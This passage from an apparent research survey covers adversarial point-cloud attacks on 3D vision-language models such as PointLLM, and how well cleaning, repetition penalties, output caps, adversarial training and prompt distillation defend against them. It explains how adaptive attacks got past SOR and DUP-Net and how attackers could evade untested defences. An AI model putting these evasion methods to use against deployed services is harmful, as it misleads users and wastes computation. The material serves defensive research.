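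The missing side of the object is a bigger problem. If a scanner captures only half of a sphere, the average position of the points moves half a radius towards the scanner. The software then centres the cloud there and rescales it, which shifts most points by several times the attack's entire budget. A perturbation calculated for the complete object would reach the model in a cloud with a different position and size and with its points grouped differently, so the attacker would have to plan for partial views.

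## Defences and how well they have worked

Researchers have tried four defences on 3D VLMs. Three clean the point cloud before the model reads it, and the fourth penalises repeated words in the answer. None stopped the attacks, even though the attacks were not designed to evade them. Stronger defences exist for point-cloud classifiers, but it is unclear how well they would protect a model that writes text.

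### How the cleaning methods work

Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random, so it may remove some of the points that matter to the attack, but it is just as likely to remove useful points.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. For each point i, it calculates dᵢ, the average distance to the k nearest points, and deletes the point if

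dᵢ > d̄ + ασ

where d̄ is the mean of these averages over the whole cloud, σ is their standard deviation and α sets how strict the test is. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, used k = 2 and α = 1.1. They then passed the remaining points to an upsampling network, which fills in a denser and more even set of points along the surface it infers. DUP-Net is the combination of the two.

Ten points around the rim of a small cup, each 1 centimetre from the next, can illustrate what SOR catches. One attack raises a single point 3 centimetres above the rim. The other raises five neighbouring points by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 centimetres, so the rim bends smoothly to the same height.

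| Quantity (cm) | One stray point | Smooth bend |
|---|---|---|
| Largest dᵢ | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Mean d̄ | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation σ | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Threshold | 2.01 | 1.45 |
| Points deleted | the stray one | none |

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that are unusually far from their neighbours. A smooth bend or dent can change a cup's shape more than a few stray points do, but it gets past SOR because neighbouring points move together and stay close. SOR's threshold also depends on the cloud itself, so if an attack roughens the whole surface, a point must be farther from its neighbours to count as an outlier.

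SOR also deletes harmless points, because random sampling of a smooth surface leaves some wide gaps by chance. With these settings, about 14% of the points in an unperturbed cloud exceed the threshold, or roughly 1,150 out of 8,192.

### Cleaning and misnamed objects

Liu and Cheung applied the three methods to their finished adversarial clouds. These are the success rates on ModelNet40, in per cent:

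| Attack | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, feature, untargeted | 85.4 | 82.8 | 84.9 | 80.5 |
| PointLLM, caption, untargeted | 82.6 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.4 |
| GPT4Point, feature, untargeted | 92.9 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 83.5 |
| GPT4Point, caption, untargeted | 91.7 | 88.3 | 90.8 | 80.5 |
| PointLLM, feature, targeted | 14.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| PointLLM, caption, targeted | 12.1 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
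| GPT4Point, feature, targeted | 17.9 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT4Point, caption, targeted | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 14.3 |

SOR did almost nothing against the untargeted attacks, as one would expect if smoothing had made neighbouring points move together. DUP-Net did better, probably because its upsampling network replaces the points instead of deleting a few, but the untargeted attacks still succeeded on more than 70% of objects. The results were similar on Objaverse, where Liu and Cheung tried only SRS and SOR. The largest drop in success rate there was from 69.7% to 60.5%, for the untargeted caption attack on PointLLM with SRS.

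Cleaning can also cause mistakes. If SRS deletes half a chair leg and the model then misnames the chair, the mistake adds to the success rate of an untargeted attack but usually counts as a failure for a targeted one. This could partly explain why SOR cut targeted success on ModelNet40 by 6% to 14% of its original level, but untargeted success by only about 1% or less. Targeted attacks also left more stray points for SOR to remove.

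Liu and Cheung don't report how often the models misname unperturbed objects after a defence is applied, but tests on a classifier give some idea. In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), SRS lowered accuracy on unperturbed ModelNet40 objects from 71.0% to 55.8%. This means that at least a fifth of the objects the classifier had named correctly were misnamed after SRS was applied. The share was at least 8% for SOR and 13% for DUP-Net. Those clouds had only 1,024 points, and denser ones should tolerate deletions better. Such errors could hide part of a defence's benefit, but they are too rare to explain attack success rates of 80% or 90%.

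### Cleaning and overlong answers

Cleaning worked better against Inflate3D. Sun and colleagues report these average answer lengths for PointLLM, in tokens:

| Input | Objaverse | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean object | 19.77 | 14.76 |
| Attacked object | 127.52 | 45.90 |
| Attacked, then SRS | 64.50 | 23.88 |
| Attacked, then SOR | 62.52 | 24.29 |
| Attacked, then DUP-Net | 62.62 | 23.20 |

The paper describes the reduction as moderate and the attack as still "highly effective". That is fair for Objaverse, where answers remained more than three times as long as those for unperturbed point clouds. But the defences removed about 60% of the extra tokens there and about 70% on ModelNet40. The defended ModelNet40 answers were barely longer than the 22.8 tokens that random noise had produced, so the calculated perturbations had little effect beyond that of noise.

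A clean object that has gone through the same defence would be a better baseline than an untouched one. Sun and colleagues came close to this by also deleting 10% of the points from clean objects at random. PointLLM's answers for these objects grew to 25.3 tokens on Objaverse and 19.3 on ModelNet40. Answers after the attack and SRS were about 2.6 times as long as these on Objaverse and 1.2 times as long on ModelNet40.

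Oddly, three quite different methods gave nearly the same results. If Inflate3D relied on stray points, SOR should have beaten random deletion. The perturbation may instead depend on the exact groups that PointLLM forms. Deleting almost any set of points changes which centres the encoder chooses and which neighbours it groups with them, so part of the perturbation no longer matches the groups it was calculated for. Chance could also play a role, because a few very long answers account for much of the average. The drop on Objaverse is about 6,500 tokens over 100 objects, slightly more than three answers at the 2,048-token cap.

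The energy figures for this test aren't reliable enough to use. Sun and colleagues report that processing the cleaned objects still took more than five times the normal energy on Objaverse. But dividing the reported energy by the reported time gives a power draw of about 230 watts with any of the defences, compared with 70 to 80 watts for clean and attacked objects without one, so something about the measurement must have changed. At PointLLM's usual 3.2 joules per token, a 63-token answer would use about 200 joules, or three times the normal amount.

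### Limits on the answer

A repetition penalty acts while the model writes. The usual version divides the score of any token that has already appeared by a fixed number if the score is positive. With a penalty of 1.1, a score of 11 becomes 10, which cuts that token's odds relative to other tokens by a factor of 2.7. The penalty helps most when a model is stuck in a loop.

Sun and colleagues tested a repetition penalty on PointLLM. The average answer about attacked objects fell from 127.52 to 94.08 tokens on Objaverse but rose from 45.90 to 59.21 on ModelNet40. They suggest that a model unable to repeat itself may write something longer and more convoluted. Punctuation might also contribute, because the penalty makes another full stop less likely once the text contains one, and Fu and colleagues found that image models are much more likely to stop after punctuation. However, the increase on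 ModelNet40 is only 1,331 tokens over 100 objects, so a single long answer could explain it. Sun and colleagues don't report how the penalty affects answers about clean objects.

The penalty was poorly suited to this attack anyway, because Inflate3D's semantic mask keeps the answers fluent. It would probably work better on the strings of letters that PointLLM produced when every point could move. Sun and colleagues also expect this but report no test of it.

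A hard cap on answer length is simpler, and it limits the computation spent on generating each answer. The 2,048-token cap in their study was too high to affect most answers. If 80 out of 100 attacked answers have 20 tokens and the other 20 have 560, a cap of 100 tokens would cut the average from 128 to 36. If an attacker improved the perturbations until every answer reached the cap, the average would be 100 tokens, which is five times the normal length but less than the average Inflate3D achieves now.

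A low cap on output length can also cut off the long answers that honest users need. Someone who asks for a detailed description of a machine may get one that stops before the part they wanted to know about. PointLLM was trained to handle such requests, so they are an ordinary use of the model. A service could set the cap according to the question, with perhaps 30 tokens for "What is this?" and 300 for a full description, or let users ask for more. An attacker could still waste up to 300 tokens on each detailed request. Neither study tests a lower cap, so it is not known how many useful answers one would cut off.

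A cap on output length also does not prevent wrong answers. The attacked PointLLM called a toy jet a spacecraft in its first sentence, well before any reasonable cap would have stopped it.

### Attacks computed with the defence in view

In all these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation without taking the defence into account. A real attacker may know or guess which cleaning method a service uses. In an adaptive attack, the attacker treats the defence and the model as one system and searches for a perturbation that fools the combined system. A good adaptive attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one, since the attacker could always use the ordinary perturbation instead.

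Zhou and colleagues expected the statistical outlier removal (SOR) step in DUP-Net to add protection because it isn't differentiable. SOR either keeps or removes each point, so the gradient gives no information about how to change that decision. DUP-Net blocked 83.8% of the otherwise successful examples from one point-shifting attack on PointNet.

Two years later, Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, got past the defence with a small change to the attack. (Their lead author is Jiachen Sun, while Shuoyang Sun led the work on Inflate3D.) At each step they did the following:

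1. Run SOR on the current cloud and note which points it keeps.
2. Treat that selection as fixed.
3. Calculate the gradient through the upsampling network and the classifier, both of which are differentiable.
4. Move the points and start again.

The researchers tested DUP-Net with the C&W attack, which looks for a small perturbation that produces a chosen label. Clouds computed against PointNet alone reduced its accuracy to 0%. With DUP-Net in front, the system classified 84.5% of the same clouds correctly, close to its 86.3% on clean clouds. An adaptive version of the attack, computed against the defended system, reduced accuracy to 0% again. It needed larger shifts, with an average l2 size of 1.62 instead of 0.77, so DUP-Net did make the attack harder. The researchers judged the altered objects almost indistinguishable from the originals, but only from pictures.

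Ordinary PGD also worked against DUP-Net, reducing the defended classifier's accuracy to 5.4% with a budget of only 0.01 per coordinate. PGD moves many points a little instead of a few points a lot, which leaves fewer outliers for the defence to remove. Inflate3D also limits the change to each coordinate, but its limit is ten times as large.

Another defence, GvG-PointNet++, is designed to detect damaged parts of the object. The network uses each local feature to predict where the centre of the whole object is, and discards the feature if the prediction is too far off. Sun, Koenig and colleagues attacked these predictions directly, so that the network discarded good features as well. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, accuracy was 17.9% under this attack, compared with 30.6% under an attack that ignored the defence. With a budget of 0.05, accuracy was 0%, compared with 5.4%.

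An attacker can also avoid creating outliers. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) describes attacks that add points within 0.025 or 0.05 of an object's surface, where statistical outlier removal (SOR) has trouble distinguishing them from the original points.

Neither Liu and Cheung nor Sun and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on a 3D VLM, so their results only show how the defences perform against an attacker who ignores them. The same procedure should work on PointLLM, since its grouping step already requires the attacker to treat a discrete choice as fixed. Against SRS, the attacker could average the gradient over many random selections of points. The 60% to 70% reduction in Inflate3D's extra tokens could shrink considerably under such an attack, so a service shouldn't rely on it.

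### Rebuilding or filtering the surface

The remaining defences have been tested on classifiers but not on models like PointLLM. Several try to repair the shape more thoroughly than SOR does.

IF-Defense, a method from 2020, removes outliers and then moves the remaining points using an implicit function, a network that represents the surface as a continuous function of position in space. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) explains that one loss pushes the points towards this surface and another spreads them evenly by increasing the distances between neighbours. This should remove roughness and clumps, but a smooth dent may survive because the network can represent it as part of the shape.

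Diffusion methods use a network that has learned to turn noisy clouds into clean ones. They add noise to the suspect cloud to drown out the perturbation, then remove the noise step by step. Too little noise leaves the attack intact, and too much erases details of the object. Ada3Diff tries to avoid both problems by estimating how distorted the input is and adjusting the amount of noise to match.

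In *PWAVEP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence that needs no training. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and measures how quickly the coordinates change across these links. Gentle curves count as low-frequency variation and fine roughness as high-frequency. They argue that attackers who want to stay unnoticed will prefer high frequencies. In their experiment, perturbations of the same total size had nearly the same Chamfer distance at every frequency, but the high-frequency ones had a smaller earth mover's distance (the least total movement needed to turn one cloud into the other). The high-frequency perturbations also looked more like surface grain than a bent shape.

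PWAVEP uses wavelets, which measure these frequencies separately around each point. It scores each point by how strongly its high-frequency components affect the classifier's loss and how unusual its distance to its neighbours is. It deletes the top 1% and removes the most suspicious frequency band from the next 9%. This lowered accuracy on clean objects by about one percentage point.

The tests include HiT-ADV, the classifier attack from which Liu and Cheung took their method of hiding perturbations. These are the classifiers' accuracies on ModelNet40, in per cent:

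| Classifier | No defence | SOR | Ada3Diff | PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurveNet | 7.9 | 71.1 | 66.4 | 82.5 |
| DGCNN | 1.3 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 77.0 |
| PointNet | 5.3 | 59.6 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| PointNet++ | 0.0 | 70.9 | 75.7 | 82.1 |

PWAVEP did best on all four. Li, Wang and colleagues tested their own version of Ada3Diff because the original code wasn't available, so the original might perform differently.

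The results in the SOR column suggest that these figures may not carry over to 3D VLMs. With SOR, the classifiers correctly identified most objects attacked with HiT-ADV, but SOR lowered the success of Liu and Cheung's closely related attacks by at most about one percentage point in the untargeted tests on ModelNet40. The number of points, the strength of the perturbations and the SOR settings could all contribute to this difference. The language model might also be easier to confuse. The 82% accuracy achieved with PWAVEP on a classifier is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on PointLLM, where it has not been tested.

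A defence can also restore the right label without restoring the shape. For one attack on DGCNN, SOR raised accuracy from almost zero to 62%, but it also increased the cloud's squared Chamfer distance from the original object, from 0.00152 to 0.00267. A classifier may need only the rough outline of a chair, but a model that has to describe the pattern on the chair's back could lose the detail it needs.

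PWAVEP would need changes to work with a text model, because it calculates its loss by treating the classifier's own prediction as the correct label. PointLLM's equivalent would be its answer, so under an output-length attack, PointLLM might have to generate the whole long answer before PWAVEP could clean the object. Using only the first few words of the answer, or replacing the text loss with one based on the point tokens, could avoid this. PWAVEP also needs access to the model's gradients. Estimating them from trial runs instead lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19 points on PointNet++.

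Li, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier but reported no attack computed through the PWAVEP defence. An adaptive attacker could put more of the perturbation into low frequencies, which the filter does not remove. That would bend the shape more visibly, so PWAVEP might still be useful by making it harder for an attack to both succeed and go unnoticed. It is not known how much distortion the attacker would need.

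Some evidence comes from models closer to PointLLM, though it concerns natural damage instead of attacks. In *Adapt-As-You-Walk Through the Clouds*, Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2025) tested models that match a point cloud with the most similar category name, using encoders trained alongside images and text. The tests covered 15 kinds of corruption, including noise and missing parts. A cleaner trained to expect one sort of damage can evidently lower accuracy on another. In one comparison, two diffusion-based cleaning methods lowered average accuracy from 59.2% to about 56%. One of them, CloudFixer, raised accuracy on 7 of the 15 kinds of corruption but lowered it on the rest, by as much as 18 points.

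One method stores typical feature vectors from earlier inputs and combines the model's prediction with a comparison to these vectors, leaving the point cloud unchanged. This raised accuracy on corrupted ModelNet40 objects by 10.55 percentage points. It might help against attacks too, but an attacker who submits many altered objects could corrupt the stored vectors.

### Training the model to resist

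Adversarial training builds the defence into the model's parameters. At each training step, the program perturbs examples to fool the current model, then trains the model to answer them correctly. This takes a lot of computation because every update requires several attack steps first.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues found that point-cloud networks benefit less from adversarial training than they could because of the way they combine points. PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over the whole cloud, so one well-placed point can determine a feature. After adversarial training, this design correctly classified 16.1% of ModelNet40 objects attacked with a perturbation budget of 0.05. Summing the features instead raised that to 25.1% but lowered accuracy on clean objects from 80.5% to 76.3%. The researchers then designed DeepSym, which sorts the values of each feature and learns how to combine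 them. Its best version reached 47.0% under attack.

Point-BERT also takes a maximum within each group of points, so it may have a similar weakness. The comparison is uncertain because its groups are much smaller than a whole cloud and twelve transformer layers follow. Retraining the encoder to keep a cloud's point tokens stable under attack could test this. The training could use the feature attack's loss in reverse, without captions or the language model, but it would still take considerable computation because every training object would need a new attack at every pass.

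Gu, Lu and colleagues tried to get similar protection with less computation. Their method, Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation (MRPD), adds ten learned vectors to a point encoder and three to the text encoder that represents the category names. Training adjusts these vectors while the original parameters stay fixed, using features from three "teacher" models as targets: an image encoder given depth images of the object, a strong 3D model given the clean point cloud, and a text encoder. The method ignores a teacher on any object whose correct category isn't among that teacher's top guesses. It discards the teachers after training, so the classifier runs almost as fast as the original.

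The researchers compared the defences under eight white-box attacks on ModelNet40. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Clean objects | Average under attack | Worst of the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.99 | 21.10 | 0.00 |
| SOR | 65.56 | 45.76 | 17.26 |
| IF-Defense | 62.93 | 59.46 | 47.65 |
| Adversarial training | 89.95 | 65.89 | 32.62 |
| MRPD | 90.52 | 72.58 | 39.99 |

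The first column is a reason to be cautious about the other two. Defences usually reduce accuracy on clean objects, but the two trained defences here raised it by about 20 points. The undefended model has no learned prompts and seems to have had no training on ModelNet40's categories. Adding only the learned text prompts raised its clean accuracy to 86.2%. SOR and IF-Defense were applied to the model without learned prompts, while adversarial training and MRPD also trained the model on the task.

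Part of MRPD's lead therefore comes from its higher accuracy on clean objects. Under attack, IF-Defense, which was tested on an untrained model, kept 94% of its clean accuracy, compared with 80% for MRPD and 73% for adversarial training. As a rough projection, if IF-Defense kept the same share on a trained model, its average accuracy under attack would be about 76%, slightly above MRPD's. A fair test would require training the prompts on clean objects and then applying each cleaning method to that model's inputs.

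An average over eight attacks also overstates how well every defence works, because an attacker can choose the most effective attack. IF-Defense ranks first in the table when each defence is judged by its worst result, although its advantage may depend on attackers who ignored it. Some results strongly suggest that the attackers did ignore the defences. With SRS in place, the classifier got 61.8% of the objects right under one attack that adds points but only 55.8% of the clean objects, and an attack aimed at the defended system shouldn't make it more accurate.

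MRPD and adversarial training build the defence into the model, so an ordinary white-box attack on the finished model already takes it into account. But the attacks in this comparison look weak. PGD lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 71.0% to 63.8%, whereas Sun, Koenig and colleagues' version, with a budget of 0.05, cut PointNet's to 1.3%.

Gu, Lu and colleagues' transfer test shows another sign of weakness. They computed the same kinds of attack on a different classifier, PointNet++, and gave the resulting clouds to the defended models. Several of these transferred perturbations did more damage than the direct ones. Under an attack called AOF, MRPD's accuracy was 54.9% when the attacker had full access and 36.2% when the perturbation came from PointNet++. An attacker with full access could use the transferred cloud instead. If the perturbations were of comparable size, taking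 the more damaging version of each attack would lower MRPD's average from 72.6% to 65.0% and that of adversarial training from 65.9% to 60.9%. MRPD's lead would narrow from 6.7 to 4.1 percentage points.

MRPD is also closer to adversarial training than its introduction suggests. According to the supplement, its prompts were trained on a mixture of clean and PGD-attacked clouds, although the introduction contrasts the method with those that rely on "costly adversarial examples". The researchers did not also train the same prompts without teachers, which would have helped separate the teachers' contribution to the protection from that of the attacked clouds.

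All of this concerns classifiers that choose from a list of names. One could add learned vectors to PointLLM's encoder in much the same way and train them to keep the point tokens stable. It is unknown whether ten vectors could protect a free-form description or keep an answer from becoming too long.

### Comparing the points with a picture

Gu, Lu and colleagues chose an image teacher because they believe geometric perturbations have much less effect once the object is rendered as a picture. They write that the image features stay "remarkably stable" under attack. If that is true, a service could render each object, ask an image model about the picture, and treat a disagreement with the point-based answer as a warning of a possible attack.

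Their main evidence is an experiment in which they removed one teacher at a time. Removing the image teacher lowered MRPD's average accuracy under attack from 72.6% to 70.2%, and removing the 3D teacher lowered it to 70.4%. This shows that the image teacher helps, but not why. They don't report how far attacks moved the image features or how accurately the image encoder classified the attacked pictures, either of which would test the claim directly.

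A rough calculation suggests that the perturbation doesn't disappear in a depth image. If the image is 224 pixels wide and the unit sphere fills the frame, a sideways shift of 0.02 moves a point about two pixels. This hardly changes the image if the point moves along a smooth surface, because the depth there is nearly the same. A shift of 0.02 towards the camera changes the brightness by about 2.5 of 255 levels. At Inflate3D's limit of 0.1, the change is about 13 levels, more than the limit of 8 used in many image attacks.

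The picture is probably also safer because the attacker calculated the shifts for a different model. To an image encoder, they are close to random noise of the same size. An attacker might remove that protection by including the image model in the calculation and searching for a shape that fools both models. The attacks on Gaussian splats have shown that changes to a 3D file can deceive models that look at renders. Fooling both models in the same way with small shifts should be harder than fooling one, but nobody has measured how much harder.

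Neither Liu and Cheung nor Sun and colleagues compared the answer from a rendered view with the point-based answer. Gu, Lu and colleagues didn't either, and their finished classifier reads only points. A test of this defence would first measure how often the two answers disagree on clean objects. Xu and colleagues measured accuracies of 53.4% for the larger PointLLM and 44.2% for LLaVA, so the two must disagree on at least 9% of objects. If their mistakes were independent and never matched, they would disagree on 76%, and disagreement would be useless as a warning of an attack.

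A newer image model shown several views would make fewer mistakes and raise fewer false alarms. But if it were much more accurate than PointLLM, a service that only needs the object's name might as well use the image model alone. Comparing the two models' answers would be most useful for questions that depend on exact geometry, such as whether two parts fit together. Those answers are also the hardest to confirm from a picture, which can hide what the points show.
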